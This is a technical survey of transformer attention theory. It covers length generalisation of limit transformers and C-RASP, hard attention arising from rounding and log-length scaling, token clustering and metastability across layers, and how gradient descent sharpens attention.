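1. It considers every transformer with context length n whose internal use of position stays the same when the input moves to a different place in the context.
2. It keeps those that match the target function on all inputs up to length n/2.
3. From these, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

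The complexity measure adds up the numbers of layers, heads and bits, the sizes and ranks of various matrices, and the squares of the positional logits over all distances. It does not penalise width. The positional term discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to occur together in training. Standard training does not penalise this term, but Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation tends to keep it bounded in wide models.

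The theorem says that two statements about a target function are equivalent:

- Some limit transformer that is PERIODIC and LOCAL computes the function.
- The complexity of the learner's choices stays bounded, and beyond some length N₀, every transformer it chooses is correct on its whole context.

If the function qualifies, a learner that has seen inputs up to length n/2 will eventually be correct on inputs up to length n, though the factor of 2 is arbitrary.

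The proof works by elimination. Only finitely many limit transformers fall within a given complexity bound, although infinitely many ordinary transformers correspond to them. Each incorrect limit transformer makes a mistake on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct limit transformers remain.

Limited precision is essential to this argument. Suppose a one-layer transformer accepts a string if a times its number of 1s is at least its number of 0s. The versions with a = 1 and a = 1.001 first disagree on a string with 1,000 1s and 1,001 0s, so training on strings of up to 2,000 symbols can't distinguish them. If a can be any real number, then whatever the maximum training length, some different values of a will agree on every training string. If a is limited to p bits and the learner is penalized for larger p, it eventually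 settles on one value.

The theorem does not give the size of N₀. It also assumes that the learner sees every input up to the training length and finds a nearly optimal solution, neither of which gradient descent guarantees. For functions that do not qualify, the learner may still generalise from n/2 to n, but Huang and colleagues prove that it fails if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs.

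### Which tasks qualify

To identify qualifying tasks, Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP, a programming language in which the only attention operation is counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far have some property. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values. The extended version can also look back a fixed distance and test a position's remainder after division by a fixed number. A program that checks whether a string contains ab works as follows:

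1. Mark every position that holds b and comes immediately after an a.
2. At each position, count the marks so far.
3. Accept if the count at the last position is at least 1.

Every C-RASP program has an equivalent limit transformer that is PERIODIC and LOCAL, so the theorem applies to it. Whether every such limit transformer has an equivalent C-RASP program is an open question.

MAJORITY and DYCK-1 have programs that use no positional information. The even-length language (aa)* needs a periodic test. PARITY has no program. To prove this, Huang and colleagues place each 1 in the middle of a long block of 0s, with all blocks the same length. Periodic tests and short look-backs then give the same results in every block, so the program would have to decide whether the number of blocks is even by counting and comparing alone. As a string of identical symbols gets longer, every such comparison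 eventually stays true or stays false, so the program cannot keep alternating between the two answers.

Another language without a program, a simple model of the flip-flop task, consists of the strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. Rightmost unique-hard attention solves it with one lookup by selecting the most recent symbol that is not e. A LOCAL limit transformer can favour recent positions only within the distance w, and a long run of e's can put the relevant symbol farther back than that. Limit transformers therefore cannot replace unique-hard ones in general, even when their attention is hard.

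Huang and colleagues rule out other tasks by measuring how much information must pass from the first half of the input to the second. In a qualifying limit transformer, the keys in the first half fall into a bounded number of groups, and the second half needs only a total for each group. For an input of length n, passing these totals takes a number of bits proportional to log n. Copying an arbitrary string requires passing a number of bits proportional to n, so it does not qualify. Neither does adding n-digit numbers, because adding zero to a number copies it.

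### Predictions against trained models

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 51–100 and 101–150. A test string counted as correct only if the model was right at every step. On the algorithmic tasks, models with learned position embeddings should generalise if the task has a C-RASP program, and models without position embeddings should generalise if it has one that uses no positional information.

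| Task | C-RASP program | Program without positions |
|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | yes | yes |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | yes | yes |
| Sorting distinct numbers | yes | yes |
| Three interleaved MAJORITY problems | yes | none found |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | yes | no |
| Copying a random string of two symbols | no | no |
| PARITY | no | no |
| Binary addition | no | no |

The results matched both columns. Of the 17 regular languages, 13 have a program. The models with embeddings generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four.

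Older measures of difficulty predicted the results less well. Addition is in AC0 and MAJORITY is not, yet models generalised on MAJORITY and failed on addition. Dot-depth, a standard measure for star-free languages, did not predict the results well either. The models generalised on a language of depth 12 but not on the flip-flop language, which has depth 2.

The experiments are a limited test of the theory. Huang and colleagues chose the size and learning rate of each model by its accuracy on lengths 51–100, so only the longest group tested generalisation independently of that choice. They also trained standard GPT-2-style models, which do not multiply logits by log n. Between lengths 50 and 150, ln n rises only from 3.9 to 5.0, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the scaling matters. C-RASP predicts on which tasks the models generalise, but this is not evidence that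 their attention was hard.

The theorem also does not cover rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode position by rotating queries and keys. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) compares two multi-step lookup tasks in models with RoPE. In one, each number is how many positions to step back. In the other, each letter identifies the next item by its content. The models solved the letter task on much longer inputs than the number task, which suggests that lookups by position are more fragile than lookups by content with RoPE too.

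### How rounding makes attention hard

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) shows that a one-layer limit transformer uses exact average-hard attention once the input is long enough, although the definition of a limit transformer doesn't require hard attention.

To round the softmax, they first subtract the highest logit from every logit, because rounding breaks softmax's shift invariance. They then replace every resulting exponential of 2^(−p) or less with 0.

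They define γ as the smallest nonzero difference between any two logits that the same query could produce. Within a layer, a logit depends only on the two tokens, their places in the repeating cycle of embeddings, and the distance between them if it is at most w. There are finitely many combinations of these, so γ is positive and does not depend on the input.

Now take a token whose logit is at least γ below the highest. After the multiplication by ln n, its exponential is at most

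exp(−γ ln n) = n^(−γ)

This is at most 2^(−p), and so rounds to 0, whenever

n ≥ 2^(p/γ)

The tokens with the highest logit each contribute exp(0) = 1, so beyond the threshold the head takes an exact average over them and gives all other tokens zero weight.

In exact arithmetic, the same head can behave very differently at the same length. If one token scores exactly γ higher than every other token, then at the threshold the others' combined weight is (n − 1) · 2^(−p) times its own. The table shows this token's weight without rounding.

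| Bits p | Gap γ | Threshold 2^(p/γ) | Winner's weight there without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 1 | 256 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 65,536 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.5 | about 4.3 billion | 0.000015 |

When the gap is above 1, log-length scaling already makes attention sharp, and rounding only removes the small weights that remain. When the gap is below 1, attention in exact arithmetic disperses as n grows, because the many small weights together outweigh the largest one. Rounding deletes those small weights and so produces hardmax, which in this case is a poor approximation to the exact softmax.

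The reduction therefore needs both assumptions. Without log-length scaling, a competitor's exponential is at most e^(−γ) at every length. It rounds to 0 only if the gap γ is at least p ln 2, which is 5.5 for 8 bits and 11.1 for 16 bits. Standard transformers lack this scaling, so if the gap is smaller than that, longer inputs never make their attention hard.

The rounding rule is also coarser than the arithmetic on most hardware. For 32-bit numbers, the underflow point makes p effectively 150. The threshold is then about 10^45 tokens with a gap of 1 and 32,768 tokens with a gap of 10.

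A large vocabulary makes the guarantee weaker still. If a query can produce 50,000 different logits within a range of 20, at least two of them are at most 0.0004 apart, and the 8-bit threshold is at least 2^20,000. This threshold covers the worst case over all possible rows. A row whose highest logit has a clear lead becomes hard much sooner, and Izzo and colleagues point out that hardmax behaviour can begin well before the threshold.

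### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo and colleagues use this reduction to replace the unknown N₀ with a formula. They consider two one-layer limit transformers, which can stand for the target function and the learned model. If their outputs differ by at most ε on every input up to length N, then they differ by at most a constant times ε on inputs of any length, provided N is of order

max( 2^(p/γ), R² T⁷ S⁶ w² / ε² )

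Here S is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and R is a bound on the size of the parameters. The first term makes attention hard, and the second comes from a simulation argument. Once attention is an average over tied tokens, the output depends almost entirely on the proportions in which those tokens occur. A short string with nearly the same proportions as a long one, and the same last few tokens, therefore gives nearly the same output. If the two models agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one. Matching the proportions for both models at once can take about 1/ε² tokens.

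The formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a training length. With a vocabulary of three tokens, an error of 0.1 and all other quantities equal to 1, the second term is 72,900. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and the other values unchanged, it is more than 10^30.

A second theorem bounds the average error instead of the worst-case error. It assumes that the tokens in each sequence are independent draws from a random distribution, and that short and long sequences come from the same process. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a token that appears only in long inputs could change the output in ways that can't be detected from short ones. The guarantee is also weaker, since an average error of ε on the training lengths allows an error of order √ε on longer ones.

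Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on two tasks: computing a sine function of the balance between two tokens in the input, and averaging the bits at every T-th position, with T from 3 to 8. On both, the test loss rose with input length and then levelled off. Training on longer sequences lowered this plateau, while a faster-varying sine function or a larger T raised it, as the theorem predicts.

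They also inspected the attention weights for T = 5. After training on long enough sequences, the models gave nearly equal weight to the relevant positions and almost none to the rest, which matches average-hard attention. But this is an easy case for softmax because a fifth of the positions tie for the highest logit at every length, so a fixed gap of 6 gives them 99% of the weight without log-length scaling or rounding. The experiment supports the assumption of hard attention on this task, but it does not test the 2^(p/γ) threshold.

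### Two layers and exact arithmetic

Izzo and colleagues drop the hardmax assumption for two-layer transformers. The first layer takes discrete tokens as input, but it outputs mixtures of tokens in proportions that can vary almost continuously. The gaps between the second layer's logits can therefore become arbitrarily small as inputs get longer. If the smallest gap is 1/n, for instance, the condition for hard attention becomes n ≥ 2^(pn), which no length satisfies. Their simulation argument also needs the first layer's output to change smoothly with the token proportions, but hardmax can change abruptly.

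They assume exact arithmetic instead, and change the scaling so that log i, where i is the query's position, multiplies only the positional term φ. Without any scaling, the influence of the last w tokens would always fade as the input grew, and the model could not implement an induction head. With it, a nearby token contributes an amount proportional to i^φ, while all the earlier tokens together contribute an amount proportional to i. The highest value of φ in a head puts it into one of three regimes:

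| Regime | Highest φ | Behaviour on long inputs | Example: weight of one nearby token at i = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token dominant | below 1 | Nearby tokens lose their influence | 1% for φ = 0.5 |
| Balanced | exactly 1 | Nearby tokens and the rest both matter | 50% |
| Position dominant | above 1 | Weight concentrates on the nearby positions with the highest φ | 99% for φ = 1.5 |

The example assumes that all content logits are 0 and that φ is positive at only one position. Attention approaches hard attention only in the position-dominant regime, where it selects by position. When content determines the attention weights, they stay soft at every input length.

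The required training length in this setting is of order (C/ε)^k, where C measures the complexity of the two models and k is at least 3. C can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. k is larger when the highest value of φ is close to the next highest value or to 1. Izzo and colleagues say it is unclear whether these gaps affect length generalization in practice or appear only because of the proof.

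They tested two-layer transformers on a generalised induction-head task, in which the model finds every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and reports how often each token came next. The loss again levelled off on long inputs, at a value that fell with training length and rose with k and vocabulary size.

### Bounds for deeper transformers

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives a bound for any number of layers. The bound applies to softmax transformers without position embeddings in which every number comes from a fixed finite set. It requires neither a logit gap nor log-length scaling.

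Henry and colleagues' proof uses automata that never return to a state they have left. Given a target transformer and a learned one, they build such an automaton to read the input and enter a special state if the two transformers ever give different outputs. If a long string leads to that state, deleting every symbol that doesn't change the automaton's state gives a string that also leads there and has length at most C, the largest number of state changes the automaton can make. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length C therefore agree exactly on every string.

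Henry and colleagues give two upper bounds on C and use the smaller. One is proportional to the number of layers and the width, but exponential in the number of entries per head. The other does not depend on width and, for a fixed alphabet, grows as a power of the number of layers.

| | Izzo and colleagues, one layer | Izzo and colleagues, two layers | Henry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Small values round to 0 | Exact | Fixed finite set of numbers |
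| Log-length scaling | All logits | Positional term only | None |
| Attention | Average-hard beyond 2^(p/γ) | Soft | Rounded softmax |
| Agreement on long inputs | Approximate | Approximate | Exact |

The greater depth comes with a smaller class of functions. These fixed-precision transformers cannot recognise MAJORITY, on which trained models generalise well. Henry and colleagues explain that a comparable bound for all of C-RASP is impossible, because *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, a 2026 paper by Andy Yang, Pascal Bergsträßer and others, proved that the necessary training length can grow faster than any computable function of the program's size. Huang and colleagues proved that a sufficient length N₀ always exists for such tasks, but no general formula can give it.

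Henry and colleagues also find that a learner can benefit far more from longer training strings than from more of them. A random string is informative only if it causes at least C state changes in the automaton. In the worst case, each symbol causes a state change with probability 1/S, where S is the size of the alphabet. With two symbols and C = 20, only about one in a million strings of length 20 is then informative, compared with 56% of strings of length 40. Doubling the length cuts the number of strings guaranteed to be enough by a factor of about 590,000. Increasing the length beyond 40 helps little.

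To test this, Henry and colleagues trained ordinary 32-bit transformers on three families of tasks: counting alternating blocks of letters, checking that every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and a version of the induction head. They kept only models with perfect training accuracy and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Harder tasks needed longer training strings and more of them, though lengthening the strings often sharply reduced the number needed. Model size mattered much less than the bounds suggest. They do not offer the bounds as numerical predictions, because the constants depend on how many different numbers the format can represent, and that number is enormous at 32 bits.

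## What does the limit show about tokens moving through many layers?

Most of the results so far are for a fixed number of layers and a growing input. Researchers have also studied what happens to a fixed input as the number of layers grows. They treat each token as a point that moves a little at every layer, and study where the points end up. Under hardmax, the points gather around a few special tokens and stay there. Under softmax with a fixed β, similar clusters can form and last for a very long time, but they eventually merge.

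### Layers as steps in time

A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at each position. The change in one vector depends on all the others, so the tokens behave like interacting particles, with depth as time. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies this system with the same query, key and value matrices at every layer, as in the language model ALBERT, and leaves out feed-forward networks, multiple heads and layer normalisation.

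In the simplest version, the value matrix is a positive multiple of the identity. The vectors would then grow without limit, so theorists shrink them by a constant factor after each layer. The update becomes

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − η)xᵢ(t) + η Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here t is the layer and η is a step size between 0 and 1. The weights αᵢⱼ come from softmax with logits β(Axᵢ) · xⱼ, where the matrix A combines the query and key matrices. Each token moves a fraction η of the way towards a weighted average of all the tokens, so no token can leave their convex hull.

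As β goes to infinity, the average becomes the token with the highest logit, or the mean of the tied tokens if there are several. If A is the identity, the token with the highest logit is the one farthest in the direction of xᵢ. Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2025) prove in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* that when A is invertible, almost every starting arrangement of tokens produces no ties at any layer. The tie rule therefore matters much less here than in work on formal languages.

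### Four tokens on a line

Take four tokens at −2, −1, 1 and 3, with A = 1 and η = 1/2. The logit of a token at x for a token at y is βxy. Under hardmax, every positive token therefore attends only to the rightmost token, and every negative token only to the leftmost.

| Layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.75 | 2.5 | 3 |
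| 3 | −2 | −1.875 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Limit | −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

The two outer tokens select themselves and never move. The inner tokens halve their distance to them at every layer.

A fifth token at 0 would have a logit of 0 for every token, so all five would tie. Average-hard attention moves it to 0.1, halfway to their mean of 0.2, and it then moves towards 3. Leftmost unique-hard attention moves it towards token 1 instead, and it ends at −2. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2024), in *Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis*, give a symmetric example with tokens at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. The mean is 0, so the middle token stays there and forms a third cluster. They believe that only highly symmetric arrangements behave this way.

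### Leaders and clusters

Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua define a leader as a token that, at some layer, has a higher logit for itself than for any other token. It stops moving at that layer and remains a leader from then on. Tokens 1 and 4 are the leaders in the example. Their clustering theorem makes four assumptions:

- The starting vectors are distinct and nonzero.
- A is symmetric and positive definite, which implies that every nonzero vector has a positive logit for itself.
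- The value matrix is a positive multiple of the identity.
- All layers use the same matrices.

Under these assumptions, there is at least one leader, and every token converges to one of finitely many points. The leaders reach the corners of a polytope (a shape with flat faces) after finitely many layers and stay there. Any other point that tokens converge to is the closest point to the origin on one of the faces, with distance measured using A. Tokens that start at different points remain distinct at every finite layer, however close they get.

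The proof is easiest to follow when A is the identity. A token moves towards one that lies at least as far out in its own direction, so its length never decreases. Away from the possible cluster points, its length eventually grows by at least a fixed amount per layer. This growth must stop because the token cannot leave the region where it started. A further argument shows that no token can move between cluster points forever.

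The longest token is always a leader at the start, but others can emerge later, so the starting positions do not directly show which tokens will lead. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua give an example with tokens at (−1, 1), (0, 3) and (12, 4) and a step size of 1/3. Initially, the first token moves towards the second and the second towards the third. After one layer, these two tokens are at (−2/3, 5/3) and (4, 10/3). The first token's logit for itself is now 3.2, against 2.9 for the second token, so it has become a leader.

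To test whether leaders can carry meaning, Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua trained a small model of this type to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its leaders tended to be the meaningful words, and other words gathered around them. But the researchers designed the model to fit the theory, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

The tokens' behaviour depends on the assumptions about the weights. If A is negative definite, tokens move towards the far side of the group instead. Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet prove that they converge to the origin, provided the step size shrinks suitably with depth and the origin stays within the region that the tokens span. In a typical multi-head transformer, each head's query and key matrices have low rank, so A cannot be positive definite. Both papers leave this low-rank case open.

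Geshkovski and colleagues' clustering paper covers more general value matrices. For example, when the value matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, which is real and positive, and A satisfies a related condition, the rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes instead of separate points. Some of ALBERT's trained value matrices meet the eigenvalue condition.

Geshkovski and colleagues prove their theorems for softmax, but the result resembles hardmax. They rescale the tokens only for the analysis, so attention still acts on the original vectors, which grow exponentially with depth. The logits grow with these vectors, which has the same effect as raising β at every layer. For tokens on a line, every attention row, with at most one exception, provably converges to a weight of 1 on either the leftmost or the rightmost token.

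Layer normalisation prevents this growth. If it gives all tokens the same length and A is the identity, every token's highest logit is for itself. Under hardmax, no token then moves, whatever the starting arrangement.

### Slow merging at finite β

Softmax gives a different final state from hardmax. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) study tokens on the unit sphere, with the query, key and value matrices equal to the identity. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single point for every finite β. The tokens therefore come together if depth goes to infinity before β, but stay where they started if β goes to infinity first.

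These results are compatible because merging can take extremely many layers. Suppose the four tokens on the line have already formed pairs at −2 and 3. A token at −2 has a logit of 4β for its own pair and −6β for the other pair, so the other pair gets e^(−10β) times as much weight as its own. At β = 1, this pulls the left pair to the right by only about 0.0001 per layer. The pull strengthens as the left pair approaches 0, and once the pair passes 0, it soon joins the right pair. Reaching 0 takes a little over 20 layers at β = 0.5, about 1,400 at β = 1 and about 14 million at β = 2. For a model with 96 layers, the depth of the largest GPT-3, hardmax would describe this example well at β = 1 but not at β = 0.5.

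Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that it occurs on the sphere. Their theorem starts with n tokens in several small, well-separated caps. Each token's dot product with the centre of its cap is at least 1 − ε, and tokens in different caps have a dot product of at most ρ. If

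β(1 − ρ − 8ε) > ln(2n²/ε)

by a sufficient margin, the tokens stay close to their original caps for a time of at least (ε/n)e^((1−ρ)β). The condition on β again contains the logarithm of n. With 1,000 tokens, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0, β must exceed about 21, and the guaranteed time is then around 10,000, where one ordinary layer corresponds to about one unit of time.

The theorem assumes that the caps already exist. In a simulation with five random tokens on a circle and β = 4, two clusters formed by time 9, lasted until about time 356, and then merged quickly. When there are many clusters, Geshkovski and colleagues expect long periods of little change separated by sudden mergers.

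Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet prove a similar result without restricting tokens to a sphere, but for a randomised form of attention. Each token picks one token at random, with probabilities equal to its attention weights, and moves towards it. If β is large enough and the tokens start in suitable positions, they quickly gather near the corners that hardmax predicts and, with high probability, stay there for a time exponential in β. For ordinary softmax, they prove only that the tokens eventually meet at one point if the step size is small enough. In their two-dimensional simulations at β = 10, adding feed-forward layers or changing the matrices distorted the clusters and could make them merge sooner, but the same stages remained visible.

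There is some evidence of clustering in a trained model. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* reports the dot products between tokens in ALBERT XLarge v2 for one paragraph from Wikipedia. More and more of them approached 1 over the model's 24 layers, and running the shared layer 48 times strengthened the effect. The tokens became more alike, which can happen with either soft or hard attention.

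Theorists disagree about whether metastability is desirable. Geshkovski and colleagues consider it useful because it delays the final collapse, in which all tokens become identical. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua consider it harmful because the clusters eventually merge and context is lost, a problem their hardmax model avoids. Both groups see the collapse as a failure.

Modern Hopfield networks, a type of associative memory, use the same update but move only a query. The stored patterns stay fixed, so they cannot merge as tokens do. Each update replaces the query with a softmax-weighted average of the patterns, and Ramsauer and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this is the attention formula. Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query is (0.8, 0.6). At β = 1, one update returns a blend with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. At β = 50, the first pattern has a weight of 0.99995,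 so the network retrieves it almost exactly. In this literature, "metastable" usually describes a state that blends several similar patterns rather than one that lasts for a limited time.

### The order of the two limits

The order of limits also matters when β and the input length n both go to infinity. If one token's logit leads all the others by a fixed amount before scaling, that token's weight goes to 1 for every n when β goes to infinity first, but to 0 for every β when n goes to infinity first. If both grow together, the result depends on their relative rates, as in the critical scaling described earlier.

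A head's output may be less sensitive to the order than its weights are, as with the random keys on a sphere described earlier. In that model, when β grows fast enough for hard selection, the output differs from the value of a perfect match because the nearest key lies some distance from the query. Bruno and colleagues prove that with n keys in d dimensions, this error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)). Ignoring constants, a million keys reduce it to about 0.03 for d = 5 but only to about 0.9 for d = 128.

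Unbounded tokens behave differently. Suppose the tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution on a line, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the logit is again βxy. With infinitely many tokens, the softmax output for a query at x is βσ²x, which grows without limit as β rises. With n tokens, the output cannot exceed the largest token, which is about σ√(2 ln n). For a positive x, the two values are equal when β is about √(2 ln n)/(σx), so hardmax approximates the output poorly when β is much smaller than that.

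### When the output depends on extreme tokens

Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, ask how quickly attention over n tokens approaches its limit for infinitely many. For normally distributed tokens under hardmax, they calculate how fast the mean output over all queries converges to zero:

1. Every positive token selects the largest token and every negative token selects the smallest. About half of the tokens do each, so the mean output is close to the average of the largest and smallest tokens.
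2. These two tokens lie near σ√(2 ln n) and −σ√(2 ln n), so their main parts cancel.
3. Their random deviations from these values do not cancel. These are of order σ/√(ln n).

The average size of the hardmax error is about 0.49σ/√(ln n), which is 0.19σ for a thousand tokens and 0.13σ for a million. Halving it requires raising n to the fourth power. The error of a plain average of the tokens would fall from 0.025σ to 0.0008σ between a thousand and a million tokens.

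The cancellation depends on the symmetry of the normal distribution. Bohbot and colleagues did not see it in real token embeddings, and suggest that skewness or dependence between tokens prevents it. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which the hardmax output does not converge. With heavy enough tails, the largest token can grow as a power of n, with random variation as large as its typical size, so the two extremes do not cancel in the limit.

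Between plain averaging and hardmax, how fast the error shrinks as the number of tokens n grows depends on H, roughly the largest logit that two tokens one standard deviation from the mean can produce. For normally distributed tokens, Bohbot and colleagues predict an error of order n^(−1/(2(1 + H²))), ignoring logarithmic factors, and their simulations agree over a wide range of H. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many tokens when H is near 0, but about 1,000 times as many when H is 2.

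Bohbot and colleagues found a similar slowdown in BigBird, a language model for long documents, after training it to classify scientific papers. Its accuracy was 86.4% with all the keys available and 84.5% with 1,101 randomly chosen keys per query, about a quarter of the total. Nearly doubling that number added only 0.7 percentage points. Documents with a larger H needed more keys to approach full accuracy. These results are evidence that sharper attention is harder to approximate from a sample of tokens, although the exact logarithmic rate applies only to the researchers' idealised case.

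## Does training push attention towards hard selection?

Hard selection requires large logit gaps, which gradient descent often produces in simplified models. In these models, the query and key matrices keep growing, and one token ends up with nearly all the attention weight. But the gap usually grows slowly, some tasks favour a blend of tokens, and developers of large models now limit the logits directly.

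### If every parameter grows

Scaling both the query and key matrices by c multiplies every logit gap by c², provided the input vectors stay the same size. Merrill and colleagues extend this idea to whole networks in a proposition from their study of norm growth. Suppose θₜ, the vector of all parameters at training step t, approaches c(t)·θ′, where θ′ is a fixed vector with no zero entries and c(t) goes to infinity. Then the network's output on each input converges to that of the saturated network.

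The proposition assumes that all parameters diverge at the same rate, up to a constant. Growth in the total norm (the length of θₜ) is not enough, because the value matrices and feed-forward layers could account for all of it. The proof also replaces θₜ with c(t)·θ′, which is valid when a row has a single largest logit but not when it has a tie. Suppose two logits are both c² in the idealised network, but one is actually c(c + 1/√c) = c² + √c. The parameters differ from their idealised values by at most 1/√c, which vanishes as c grows, but the gap between the logits grows as √c, so softmax selects one token where the saturated network averages two.

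Merrill and colleagues tested whether parameters grow in practice by examining 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The parameter norm grew in proportion to √t, and it grew faster in later layers. If the query and key matrices follow this trend, the gaps grow in proportion to t, so a gap of 0.1 at step 1,000 becomes 10 at step 100,000.

However, a random walk also produces √t growth. If each update δₜ is at right angles to the current parameters, Pythagoras' theorem gives

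‖θₜ₊₁‖² = ‖θₜ‖² + ‖δₜ‖²

and steps of constant length produce a norm proportional to √t. This model fits T5 fairly well. The cosine similarity between the updates and the parameters rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards 0. Norm growth alone is therefore weak evidence that training reinforces the selections a model has already made.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the parameter vectors at successive checkpoints pointed in almost the same direction, which they read as a sign that the direction converges. The random-walk model also predicts this alignment. In this model, the angle between successive vectors is about 1/√t, which tends to zero, but the sum of these angles grows without bound, so the direction can keep drifting.

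### Comparing models with their saturated versions

Merrill and colleagues then multiplied the parameters of several pretrained models by 1,000 and compared the models' internal representations on 100 sentences before and after the change. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet. It was 0.65 for RoBERTa, which reached 0.94 one layer earlier. Untrained copies of the models, except T5, scored close to 0.

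Small language models that the researchers trained themselves, with 38 million parameters, scored 1.00. In the saturated versions of the models trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, most heads attended either to about 1 position or to about 41. The average number of positions available was also about 41, so the heads in the second group averaged over the whole context.

These scores are only weak evidence that attention was hard, because they compare representations instead of attention weights. Suppose a head splits its weight almost evenly between the values (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). Its output is about (1, 0), while hardmax returns (1, 0.3) if the first token is slightly ahead. The cosine similarity is 0.96, although the top weight has changed from about 0.5 to 1. Residual connections can keep the similarity high even when attention changes more, because they carry much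 of each vector past the attention step. Untrained T5 also has a high score, so some of the similarity can come from the architecture or the initial parameters. A direct test would compare the attention weights before and after rescaling.

### What the gradient does to one row

The optimisation theory starts from the derivative of softmax. Suppose a fixed linear output layer turns the value at position j into a number uⱼ, which measures how strongly that token supports the correct answer. Call this the token's usefulness. The head's output then has usefulness f = Σ αⱼuⱼ, and

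∂f/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(uⱼ − f)

If the loss falls as the tokens' attention-weighted average usefulness f rises, gradient descent raises the logits of tokens that are more useful than this average and lowers the others. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the loss is lowest when the most useful token has all the weight. No finite logits achieve this, so training can keep widening the gap between that token's logit and the others indefinitely.

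The same formula shows why this widening slows down. With two tokens, the derivative with respect to the winner's logit is α(1 − α) times the difference in usefulness, where α is the winner's weight. This factor is 0.25 when α is 0.5, 0.0099 when α is 0.99, and 0.00005 when α is 0.99995. For large gaps it is about e^(−γ). Under gradient descent with a fixed step size, the gap therefore grows roughly as ln t, so training for ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

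Saturation is a bigger problem when the head puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token. If the useful token's weight is close to 0, the factor is again tiny, and the head receives almost no training signal to correct the error. In *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024) therefore assume that the query and key matrices start small.

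Hardmax removes the gradient signal completely. In the row (5, 3, 1), raising the second logit to 3.1 or even 4.9 leaves the weights at (1, 0, 0), so the derivative is zero. At a tie the weights jump, and no derivative exists. The value matrix can still receive a gradient through the selected token, but the query and key matrices receive none through the attention weights, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train them to select the right token.

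Top-k attention, which applies softmax only to the k highest logits in each row, avoids this problem if k is at least 2. (With k = 1, the selected weight is always 1, as in hardmax.) *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) found that models with top-k attention could learn structured-language tasks significantly faster than models with full softmax, and generalised as well or better. The paper attributes this to the narrower range of the remaining logits, which makes softmax less sensitive to changes in its input. A head can therefore ignore most tokens and still train efficiently, as long as it can compare a few of them.

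### Which token wins, and how quickly

Many choices of query and key matrices can give the same tokens the highest logits. The two matrices can be combined into a single matrix W, so that the logit of token j is xⱼ · Wz, where z is the vector that forms the query. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* and *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (both Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) show that gradient descent tends to favour the direction of W that makes the smallest gap between the top logits and the lower ones as large as possible for a given size of W. A support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups of data points, uses the same principle.

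Let W* be the smallest matrix that gives the selected token a lead of at least 1 over every other token in every training sequence. Once W points in the direction of W*, the smallest gap in the training data is

γ = ‖W‖ / ‖W*‖

so growth in the norm of W translates directly into sharper attention.

Without further assumptions, however, the selected token need not be the most useful one. When W is large, nearly all the attention outside the selected token falls on the tokens with the next-highest scores, so the gradient depends mainly on how the selected token compares with those. A token that is more useful than these close competitors can stay selected even if a token with a still lower score is more useful. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to such a local solution if its starting point has a large enough norm and a direction close enough to the solution's.

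Proofs that training makes attention select the best token need stronger conditions. A common one is that all the other tokens in a sequence are equally useful. A suitable W* must also exist. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that one exists for almost every dataset if the token vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are training sequences, and at least n − 1 dimensions for sequences of n tokens. Large language models have thousands of dimensions but train on trillions of tokens, so they are far from meeting this condition, although a suitable W* may still exist for a particular task.

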